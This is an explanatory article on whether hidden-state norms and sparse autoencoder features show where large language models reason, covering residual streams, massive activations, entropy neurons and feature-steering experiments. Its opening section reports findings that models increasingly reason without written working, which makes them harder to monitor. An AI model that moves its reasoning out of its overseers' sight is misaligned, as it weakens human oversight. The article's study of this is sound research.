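# Hidden-state norms and sparse autoencoder features as indicators of where reasoning happens in large language models

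## Hidden states, sparse autoencoders and what "where reasoning happens" can mean

Researchers use hidden-state norms and sparse autoencoder features to find out where a large language model reasons. A hidden-state norm is the length of a vector that the model computes for a piece of text. The features are directions that a second, smaller network has learned to identify in such vectors. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model reasons, certain features become strongly active in its late layers and the norm grows with them, so the norm alone can measure "reasoning intensity".

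Researchers look inside the model because the reasoning it writes out covers only part of its computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

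### Hidden states and their norms

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A layer contains two blocks. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. A token's vector is therefore a running sum, the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the step from one layer to the next in a simplified form that leaves out the rescaling inside the blocks:

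hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + attention output + MLP output

A token's hidden state at a layer is the value of the sum after that layer. A response of 500 tokens from a model with 36 layers has 18,000 hidden states, one for each token at each layer. The model converts the hidden state at the last layer into a probability for every possible next token.

Because the hidden state is a running sum, at layer 30 it still contains what layers 1 to 29 added, unless a later block has cancelled it. So finding something at layer 30 does not mean that layer 30 computed it.

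The norm of a hidden state, written ‖h‖, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For example, the hidden state (2, 3, 6) has norm √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. The vectors (6, −2, 3) and (0, 0, 7) also have norm 7, so you can't tell from the norm where a vector points or whether its length comes from many coordinates or just one. Norms tend to grow with depth in trained models, but a block can also add a vector that reduces the norm. If the next block adds another (2, 3, 6) to the first example, the norm doubles to 14, but if it adds (0, 0, −6), the norm falls to about 3.6.

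### From neurons to features

A hidden state holds many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that when a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its internal values reflect that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the statement concerns a location. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists other information that researchers have recovered from the residual stream, including syntactic parse trees and the correct answers to some questions that a model answered wrongly.

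Individual neurons, the single coordinates inside a network, are a poor place to look for these separate items because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more items than it has coordinates by giving each item its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

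Zhao illustrates this with five directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. Each item is read by projecting the vector onto its direction. If only the first item is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1 and each neighbour's is 0.31, an error small enough for a threshold to remove. If the first and third are both active with strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the second, which is inactive, has a reading of 0.62. The packing therefore works as long as few items are active at the same time, but it makes every coordinate a mixture of items.

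A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. Researchers collect a large number of hidden states, usually from one layer, and train a small network to rebuild them from a long list of numbers of which most are zero. The network has two parts:

encoder: f = ReLU(E·h + e)

decoder: ĥ = D·f + b

Here E and D are learned matrices, e and b are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The list f is much longer than h. Each column of D is a feature, a direction in hidden-state space, and the matching entry of f is that feature's activation on the token. Training minimises

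‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the activations)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which increases as the reconstruction becomes less accurate. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activation, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. According to Shu and colleagues, a large λ discards information, while a small one leaves the code dense and hard to interpret.

A small example has a hidden state of two numbers, (3, 4), and a dictionary of three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of E are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 4), and the offsets e are −3.5, −4.5 and −20. The encoder computes 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 and 9 + 16 − 20 = 5, which ReLU turns into the code (0, 0, 5). With b at zero, the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the hidden state exactly. The code (3, 4, 0) would also rebuild the vector exactly, but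 its activations add up to 7 instead of 5, so the penalty favours the code with a single active feature. That feature's activation, 5, equals the norm of (3, 4) because it is the only active feature and its direction has length 1. The idea that norms might track features in real models starts from this relationship.

An SAE produces one possible list of the items in a model. Zhao notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two items that always occur together in the training data, and a dictionary of another size may divide the same material differently. The features are also unnamed until somebody labels them, based on the text on which they are active or on a statistic. "Reasoning feature" is one such label, and it remains a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it.

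### Answers with and without a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Writing it gives the model more computation, because each token becomes input for the next pass through the layers, which can then use results from earlier passes. Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, can answer the same question with a chain of thought (a thinking response) or without one (a non-thinking response). Zhang and colleagues compare such pairs to find the features that are more active when the model thinks.

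A non-thinking response can still involve reasoning, because a model can do some of the work in its hidden states without writing it down, and this ability is growing. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately, and that some architecture changes also help. The pair of thinking and non-thinking responses therefore contrasts written reasoning with whatever unwritten reasoning remains. The two responses also differ in length and vocabulary.

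### What the claim "reasoning happens here" asserts

"Where" can refer to a layer, a token or a direction. A claim about layers compares depths, as when Zhang and colleagues hold that reasoning concentrates in roughly the last quarter of the stack. A claim about tokens compares positions in a response, as when they observe high norms on words such as "if" and "but". A claim about a direction concerns one line through hidden-state space, such as an SAE feature, wherever in the text it becomes active. Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. For example, a feature that marks the same tokens at every depth is informative about tokens but not about layers.

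"Happens" is harder to define. It can mean that a signal of reasoning is present at a location, that the model needs that location to reason, that the location serves reasoning specifically, or that a quantity computed there measures how much reasoning goes on. Interpretability papers often shift between these meanings. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to the findings themselves.

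**Presence.** Researchers can establish presence by showing that something in the hidden states differs reliably between text with reasoning and text without it, on examples not used to find the signal. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. A feature that is more active on reasoning text is the same kind of evidence. Such evidence doesn't show whether the model uses the signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns of "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and such information can easily remain in a hidden state because it is a running sum.

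This can lead a researcher to the wrong layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In its last layer, probes recovered the count very well from the tokens that covered the objects, but overwriting those tokens with values from another run no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting the object tokens changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. A researcher using only the probe would have placed the counting too late. Because this was a vision model doing a simple task, the result doesn't show where language models reason, but it does show that the layer where information is most readable isn't necessarily the layer where it is computed.

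To test whether hidden states are **necessary** for reasoning, researchers remove or change them while the model runs and check whether its reasoning suffers. The crudest method, ablation, sets values to zero. Because a hidden state carries many kinds of information at once, a wrong answer after ablation may come from lost grammar as easily as from lost reasoning. Ablation can also produce vectors unlike any the model encounters in ordinary use. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend activation patching, which replaces hidden states with those from a second prompt that differs in one respect. For example, if the original prompt is the same sentence about another landmark, swapping in values from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence form.

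Putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean values were necessary to keep the behaviour, while putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. If a result requires two components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, so a redundant component can look unused. Language models do contain such backups. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components made up for about 70 per cent of the effect that an ablation had removed, so ablating even an important component may change the output only modestly.

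Sufficiency is an especially poor guide to which layers do the reasoning. A clean hidden state from layer 30 already reflects clean computation in every layer below, so restoring it can restore the answer even if the reasoning was finished by layer 15. Steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states to push behaviour one way, has a related weakness. Joshi and colleagues grant that a successful steering vector can influence the behaviour, but the model may not use that direction when it isn't being steered.

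**Specificity.** A signal can be present, and a component necessary, without either being specific to reasoning. If suppressing a layer ruins both arithmetic and the model's ability to finish an ordinary sentence, the damage to arithmetic doesn't show that the layer has a particular role in reasoning. Similarly, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that seems to find grammatical categories in a model but may only have learned to identify individual words, since most words belong to one category. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that one can seldom know whether a probe has found the property of interest or another property that accompanied it in the training examples.

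Reasoning is likely to occur together with certain phrases ("therefore", "wait, let me check"), longer responses and harder questions. To show that a signal is specific to reasoning, a study has to separate reasoning from these factors. It can insert the phrases into text that contains no reasoning and check whether the signal appears, or remove them from a sound argument and check whether the signal remains. An intervention also needs controls, such as an equally large change at other tokens, and a test on tasks that require little reasoning. A larger sample of the same thinking and non-thinking pairs does not help, because these factors accompany reasoning in every pair.

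**Amount.** Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim: they call the norm a signal of reasoning intensity and use it to select the candidate response with the highest intensity. For this to work, the norm must rise when the model reasons more and stay the same when only something else changes. A given norm must also indicate the same amount of reasoning wherever norms are compared. If norms grow with depth on any text, a norm of 200 at layer 30 and a norm of 50 at layer 10 do not show four times as much reasoning at layer 30. High probe accuracy does not establish the amount of reasoning either. *Beyond Decodability* stresses that it shows that information is available, not how much the information shapes the hidden state.

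The natural test would vary the number of dependent steps in a problem, say two, four or eight, while keeping the length and wording the same, and check whether the measure changes with the number of steps. This assumes that a model reasons more when a problem has more steps, but it may take a shortcut or recall the answer from training. Physicists could calibrate early thermometers against melting ice and boiling water, but researchers have not agreed on a comparable fixed point for reasoning intensity. A strong correlation between norms and reasoning features therefore shows only that two uncalibrated measures agree.

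## What determines the norm of a hidden state

Factors other than reasoning can give a hidden state a large norm. Norms rise with depth on any text, and the first token of a prompt often has a norm many times that of its neighbours. The last layer can also increase the norm when the next token is hard to predict. Any assessment of Zhang and colleagues' proposal that norms track reasoning has to account for these other causes.

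### Growth with depth

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the hidden-state norm of an ordinary token grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, or about eightfold over all 48 layers (1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3). The test texts were dozens of typical passages like those GPT-2 might have seen in training. Growth was steadiest between layers 5 and 41, and only the first position and padding tokens departed from the pattern.

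Part of this growth comes from adding vectors. If a block adds a vector u at right angles to the hidden state, the new norm is √(‖h‖² + ‖u‖²), which is larger than ‖h‖. Unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, therefore expect the norm to rise unless updates consistently point against the existing state. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, calculate that the sum of L independent random vectors of length 1 has an expected squared norm of L, so its length is about √L.

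Hidden-state norms in GPT2-XL grow faster than they would if each layer added a vector of the same length in a random direction. Going from 24 such vectors to 48 would lengthen the sum by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, whereas growth of 4.5 per cent per layer gives a factor of 2.9 over 24 layers. Later layers must therefore be adding longer vectors, and attention and MLP outputs in GPT2-XL do become longer with depth. A layer has to add a vector about 30 per cent as long as the state to lengthen it by 4.5 per cent, if the vector is at right angles to the state.

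Much of this growth in norm seems to be built into the weights. When researchers fed random vectors of a fixed size into GPT2-XL's MLPs, the output norms grew between layers 30 and 43 at the same rate as on real text, although they were much larger overall. Random vectors contain no argument, so the growth can't depend on the content of a passage.

Why training produces such weights is less certain. Most current language models are pre-norm transformers, in which each block receives a copy of the hidden state rescaled to a standard length and adds its output to the original. To erase an earlier vector, a block would have to add that vector's exact negative, but the rescaled copy contains no information about the original's length. Training may more easily find weights that add longer new vectors, which make the old ones relatively small. However, norms in some models fall across some of the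 layers, so erasure must be possible to some extent.

Newer models show the same growth in very different amounts. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) each measured it over a selected range of layers:

| Model | Growth in norm over the layers studied | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
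| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | 3.1 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama | 8.8 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | 3.7 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

Absolute norms differ even more. At each layer studied, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times those in Llama. A norm of 200 can therefore be high in one model and low in another.

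Researchers disagree about whether this growth is useful. Figliolia and Millidge regard it as a flaw that weakens the late layers. Srivastava and Kanan (*LayerRoPE*, 2026) think it encodes depth. They examined 16 language models from nine families and found that the learned weights in the rescaling step also grow and change direction steadily from layer to layer. They then built a model with an explicit depth code, which let the residual stream grow even larger. They estimate that this model used 3.4 times less training compute to match a standard model with 1.3 billion parameters. On both accounts, the growth comes from how a transformer processes any text.

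### Massive activations and attention sinks

A few tokens depart from this gradual curve. They carry massive activations, which are extremely large values in a handful of coordinates. Under one common definition, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos note in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) that small models show the same pattern at lower values.

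Whether a token carries massive activations depends mostly on its position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, put every item in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. Over 98 per cent produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so anywhere else. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention block applies the same transformation to it in every prompt. Full stops and newlines can end up in a similar state because they attend strongly to themselves in early attention heads, whatever the context.

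In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP in layer 7 adds the extreme values, and the MLPs in layers 35 and 36 cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The values persist in between because the blocks there add very little to those coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer. The first token's norm thus jumps early, stays high and drops near the end, where the norms of ordinary tokens tend to be highest. A plot of average norm against depth can therefore change shape depending on whether it includes the first token.

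*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports individual values as high as about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The clearest measurements of the effect on whole norms come from Delisle and Tan (2026), who ran Qwen3-8B-Base on 128-token passages in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. At layers 7 and 18, about 0.8 per cent of tokens, or roughly one per passage, had norms more than 20 times the median. At layer 30, the same share had norms between 10 and 20 times the median.

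These few tokens dominate any statistic that depends on the norm. At layer 18, a single direction accounted for 99.1 per cent of the variance among hidden states, but only 2.5 per cent once the outlying tokens were removed. Leaving out the first position does not always remove this effect. It reduced the leading direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

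Massive activations usually occur on tokens that serve as attention sinks. An attention head must distribute a total weight of 1 over the available tokens, even when none of them is useful. In many heads, most of the weight then goes to one uninformative token, the sink. Rescaling helps make this token easy to distinguish from others. The vectors (1000, 3, −2) and (1000, −4, 5) both become nearly (1.73, 0, 0) after rescaling, so the attention block receives almost the same input from tokens with different content. The model can learn to direct surplus attention to this nearly constant vector by default.

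Attention sinks don't require massive activations, though. Sun and colleagues trained language models of 7 billion parameters with different designs. In the standard pre-norm model, the largest activation was 3,818. Normalising each block's output as well reduced this to 520, while the share of attention sinks barely changed (46.0 against 44.7 per cent) and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Massive activations are therefore mostly a by-product of where the model applies normalisation, and a model can predict text just as well without them.

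*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers a reason why standard training still produces massive activations. Training adjusts weights using gradients, which are error signals passed backwards through the network. Because many later tokens attend to the sink, their gradients accumulate there. A gradient shrinks in proportion to the scale of the hidden state as it passes back through the normalisation step, so a state with a very large norm reduces the excess. When the researchers weakened the gradients in another way, massive activations largely disappeared but the attention sinks remained.

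McClendon and colleagues followed massive activations through training, using small models of their own and saved checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models. Chance determines which coordinates become massive. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds shared none of their three largest coordinates. Within a run, the largest coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and then grew relative to the rest. Between step 16,000 and the end of training, the top three increased their share of the sink token's squared norm from 55 to 99 per cent.

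The eventual size of massive activations depends partly on weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights. In a model of 51 million parameters, typical activations kept growing when the researchers switched off weight decay near the peak, and shrank when they left it on. The peak size of the massive activation varied roughly with the inverse square root of weight decay, so quadrupling weight decay would roughly halve the peak. Two models that reason equally well could therefore have very different norm outliers because their developers chose different training settings.

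### Why blocks respond to direction and not to length

Most recent models rescale hidden states with RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of coordinates, and the formula leaves out a learned weight for each coordinate. The hidden state (2, 3, 6) has norm 7, and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.49, 0.74, 1.48). The state (4, 6, 12) has twice the norm but gives the same result. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates.

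Doubling a hidden state thus leaves the input and output of the next block unchanged, but that output changes the direction of the doubled state less. Suppose that a block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the hidden state. A state of length 50 turns by about 11 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 10/50), while one of length 200 turns by only about 3 degrees. Since later blocks respond to direction, the same update has roughly a quarter of the effect on the longer state.

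Figliolia and Millidge point out that a block can't correct for this effect in individual tokens, because the rescaling has removed the information about length. Training can only fit the size of a block's output to the average norm at that depth. If a token's norm is unusually high, later blocks will tend to alter its content less than that of other tokens. A high norm could then indicate that a token undergoes less further processing, which is hard to reconcile with interpreting the norm simply as the amount of reasoning under way.

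Their alternative, a norm-agnostic network, keeps length and direction separate. It removes the part of each layer's output that lies along the current hidden state, sets the length of the remainder, and uses it to rotate the state by an amount that does not depend on the norm. The network carries the length separately, and the length affects only how strongly the final output probabilities concentrate on the top choices. In their experiments, these networks achieved a lower training loss than standard transformers, especially when deep. Norms in the standard models were up to 120 times those in the norm-agnostic ones.

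Franke and colleagues report a similar benefit from holding hidden states at an approximately constant length. Their models trained up to 40 per cent faster than a comparable standard design. Both groups' results show that a language model can work without large differences in length, although neither group tested norms as a measure of reasoning. If a network fixes every hidden state at exactly the same length, any trace of reasoning in a hidden state has to be in its direction.

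### How the last layer uses the norm to adjust confidence

A final normalisation rescales the last hidden state, and the unembedding matrix then converts it into logits, one score for each possible next token, which become probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that the normalisation confines a model's logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, because it places every state on a sphere of fixed radius before the unembedding. Doubling the last hidden state therefore has no effect on the prediction.

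Adding length in a new direction can make the model less confident without changing the ranking of tokens. Suppose that the last hidden state has length 3 and that all of it affects the logits through the unembedding. A neuron then adds a vector of length 4, at right angles, in a direction that has almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding. The total length becomes 5, so after rescaling the original part is only 3/5 as long as before. Every difference between logits shrinks by the same factor. If the top token's logit led the runner-up's by 5, it now leads by 3, and the odds in favour of the top token fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

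In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that work in this way. They are called entropy neurons, after the measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers set six of them to their average values, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's loss. When they repeated the test with the scale of the final normalisation held constant, much of the change disappeared. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two tests gave about the same result.

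Entropy neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each followed by an exact repeat that the model could predict with great confidence. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the repeat, the output's entropy fell by up to 70 per cent. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right but reduced it where the model was confidently wrong.

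Later work has confirmed the mechanism and found it in newer models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models and found that switching off the top three entropy neurons then had almost no effect. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) identified entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B and Phi-1.5. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights in GPT-2 but smaller output weights than other neurons in Llama-3-8B, so a search for large weights would miss those in Llama-3-8B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base Llama and Mistral models with their instruction-tuned versions and found nearly the same entropy neurons in both.

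In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) altered the last hidden state in the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, where entropy neurons add length, while holding the normalisation scale fixed. In ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, these changes affected the prediction several times as much as random changes of the same length. After "She poured the milk into the", for instance, such directions can help decide between "cup" and "glass". Length added there can therefore change which token wins as well as how confident the model is, which corrects part of the earlier account.

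### What a claim about norms and reasoning has to rule out

Because norms grow with depth, a fair comparison of reasoning with other text must use the same layer of the same model. Even then, absolute differences can mislead. If some property of a text raises every norm by 5 per cent, the gap is 5 in a layer where the usual norm is 100 and 40 in a layer where it is 800. The property would appear to act mainly in the late layers, although its relative effect is the same in every layer.

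Hidden-state norms also vary little within a layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found this in seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The relative spread of the norms is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of coordinates, so a model with four times as many coordinates would have about half the spread. Hidden states differ mostly in direction. A norm-based measure of reasoning therefore has to rely on small differences among ordinary tokens or on a few outliers, which can easily be attention sinks.

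Token type and position therefore need separate controls. Averages should exclude the first token and any delimiters with massive activations, since a response with more line breaks may contain more of these delimiters. For the remaining tokens, comparisons should use the same words at similar positions in text with and without reasoning. Otherwise, a high norm on "but" may be attributed to reasoning when the word has a high norm in any text.

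Output uncertainty is the hardest of these factors to separate from reasoning, because a model may well be less certain where an argument can go several ways. Entropy neurons increase the norm in the last layer when they lower the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues observed high norms on words such as "if" and "but", which many different continuations can follow. A test would have to compare tokens with equal entropy and see whether those in reasoning text still have the higher norm.

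## How features come to be labelled as reasoning features

An SAE can learn tens of thousands of features, so researchers who study reasoning need a rule for choosing which ones to label. Some look for features that are active near words such as "wait". Others compare responses with and without a chain of thought, or train the SAE on whole steps of reasoning instead of single tokens. The rule determines what the label means. If a researcher chooses a feature because it is active near "wait", that activity is initially the only evidence for the label.

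### Selecting features by vocabulary

Models trained to reason often write words such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, hypothesised that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model. To build a vocabulary of such words, they compared solutions by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, with formal solutions to the same problems. They took the words whose frequency differed most, dropped those that are common in books, and chose ten of the rest by hand.

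They then looked for matching features in layer 19 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. DeepSeek had distilled this model from R1, which means training it to imitate R1's outputs. The SAE had 65,536 features, and its training data was a billion tokens, half from chat conversations and half from R1's reasoning. The researchers ranked the features by a measure they call ReasonScore:

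ReasonScoreᵢ = sᵢ(near) · Hᵢ^α − sᵢ(elsewhere)

Here sᵢ(near) is feature i's share of the total feature activation on tokens close to one of the ten words, from two tokens before it to three after. The second share, sᵢ(elsewhere), covers all other tokens. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words:

Hᵢ = −(1 / log 10) · Σ p log p

where p is the fraction of that activation that falls near a given word. The exponent α, which they set to 0.7, controls how much an uneven spread lowers the score.

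Suppose a feature accounts for 0.5 per cent of activation near the ten words and 0.1 per cent elsewhere. If it is equally active near all ten, H is 1 and the score is 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.004. If it is equally active near five of them and silent near the rest, H is about 0.70, H^0.7 is about 0.78, and the score falls to 0.0029. If it is active only near "wait", H is 0 and the score is negative. ReasonScore therefore filters out features that detect a single word, but not a feature that responds to hedging in general, whether or not the model is reasoning.

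Galichin and colleagues took the 200 features with scores in the top 0.3 per cent and inspected the texts on which each one was active. They kept 46 that seemed to them to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection, and could not confidently classify the other 154. The final label therefore depended largely on human judgement, even with the formula.

To test the features, they steered the model along one feature's direction d at a time:

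h′ = h + γ · f_max · d

The factor f_max is the feature's highest observed activation, and the researchers set the strength γ to 2. In a first trial on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point. Another 29 had little effect or lowered accuracy by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. The researchers then tested the best nine further, along with feature 3942, which shortened responses. These tests included AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote over four responses and the average reasoning length for four of the features.

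| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11,100 | 93.0% | 3,400 |

The largest gains in accuracy and in length came from different features. When the researchers amplified feature 61104, which they associate with uncertainty, the model solved four more AIME problems with slightly shorter reasoning. Amplifying feature 16778 lengthened the reasoning on MATH-500 by 20.5 per cent, but the model solved only one more AIME problem. Amplifying feature 3942 also led to one more solved AIME problem, but it shortened the reasoning. Five features increased both accuracy and length on all three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of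 graduate-level science questions. The gains on MATH-500 are partly due to selection, because the researchers had picked the features for doing well on those problems. They also compared steering with no steering, so the results don't show what amplifying some other feature equally strongly would do.

A test of when these features appear gives better evidence for the label. The researchers trained an SAE on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with general text, then continued its training after switching to reasoning text, to the distilled model, or to both. They counted a feature as present if the SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to that feature was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). None of the 46 features was present at the start or after switching only the model, and 4 per cent were present after switching only the text. After switching both, 60 or 51 per cent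 were present, depending on the order of the switches.

If the features only detected ten words, the ordinary Llama should also have had them when it read the same reasoning text. Training on R1's outputs therefore seems to have changed how the model represents these passages. But Galichin and colleagues point out that the test would miss a feature whose direction had merely rotated during training.

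### Selecting features by contrast

Contrastive selection does without a word list. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang and colleagues generate a thinking and a non-thinking response to each question in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They train a separate SAE for every layer and score each feature by the difference between two averages:

Δzᵢ = (mean activation of feature i on thinking tokens) − (mean activation of feature i on non-thinking tokens)

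The features with the highest Δz in a layer become its reasoning features. Here is a small example with a thinking response of ten tokens and a non-thinking response of four:

| Feature | Thinking response | Non-thinking response | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 on two tokens, 0 on eight | 0 on all four | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| B | 3 on all ten | 1 on all four | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| C | 8 on all ten | 8 on all four | 8 − 8 = 0 |
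| D | 1 on all ten | 5 on all four | 1 − 5 = −4 |

Feature C, which might represent the topic of mathematics, is excluded because it is equally active in both responses. D might mark the format of a final answer. A ranks first. If its two tokens are "wait" and "so", it may track a change of plan or only those two words, and the calculation gives 4 in either case. B ranks second, although a feature that stays active throughout the chain of thought could be a better sign of continuing reasoning.

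The score uses averages, so a longer response doesn't score higher just for having more tokens, but it does contain different tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that the contrast isolates reasoning because both responses have the same meaning, but their word clouds for Qwen3-8B make this doubtful. At layer 20, the top five features were most active on words such as "polynomial", "quadratic" and "vector". These topic words should cancel out if the two responses had the same content. The direct answer is probably too short to contain many of them.

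At layer 30, the top features were most active on "but", "so", "thus" and "if". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the content of the problem to the control of reasoning. But direct answers contain few connectives, so the same selection method would also pick a feature that responds only to connectives.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an SAE-based steering method as a baseline. It raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60.0 to 65.0 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent in the R1-distilled Llama-8B. But on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school arithmetic problems, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 68.0 to 65.9 per cent.

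Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, studied the same two kinds of response but did not subtract one from the other. They used layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, also distilled from R1, and a large collection of mathematics problems. They trained one SAE on 108 million thinking tokens and another on 65 million non-thinking tokens. Each SAE has its own dictionary, so a feature in one has no automatic counterpart in the other. The researchers therefore ranked features within each mode by total activation volume, the sum of a feature's activations over all tokens.

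This ranking favours features that are active everywhere. In the example above, C would come first with a total of 80, ahead of A with 40 and B with 30, although C doesn't distinguish thinking from non-thinking. The top features in this study are therefore the most active ones in thinking responses, but they may not be specific to them.

The leading thinking feature, 4416, was active during trial calculations and on phrases such as "Let's see" and "isn't working". The leading non-thinking feature, 10770, was active on LaTeX, the code that typesets formulas. Cheng and colleagues then reduced the activation of three top thinking features, one at a time, while the model wrote its chain of thought. They counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me", which they call metacognitive markers, and checked whether the model still put its final answer in the required box.

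| Feature suppressed | Metacognitive markers per 1,000 tokens | LaTeX expressions per 1,000 tokens | Length of output | Boxed answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | −40.3 | +454% | 0% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | −35.2 | +410% | 10% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | −29.5 | +107% | 0% |

Suppressing feature 4416 reduced metacognitive markers, which fits the feature's label. But all three suppressions also made the output longer and more repetitive and nearly eliminated boxed answers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share features. The model may also need any feature this active to write coherent text. Suppressing equally active features with no link to reasoning would test this. The experiment measured properties of the text but not whether the answers were right, so it provides little evidence about reasoning ability.

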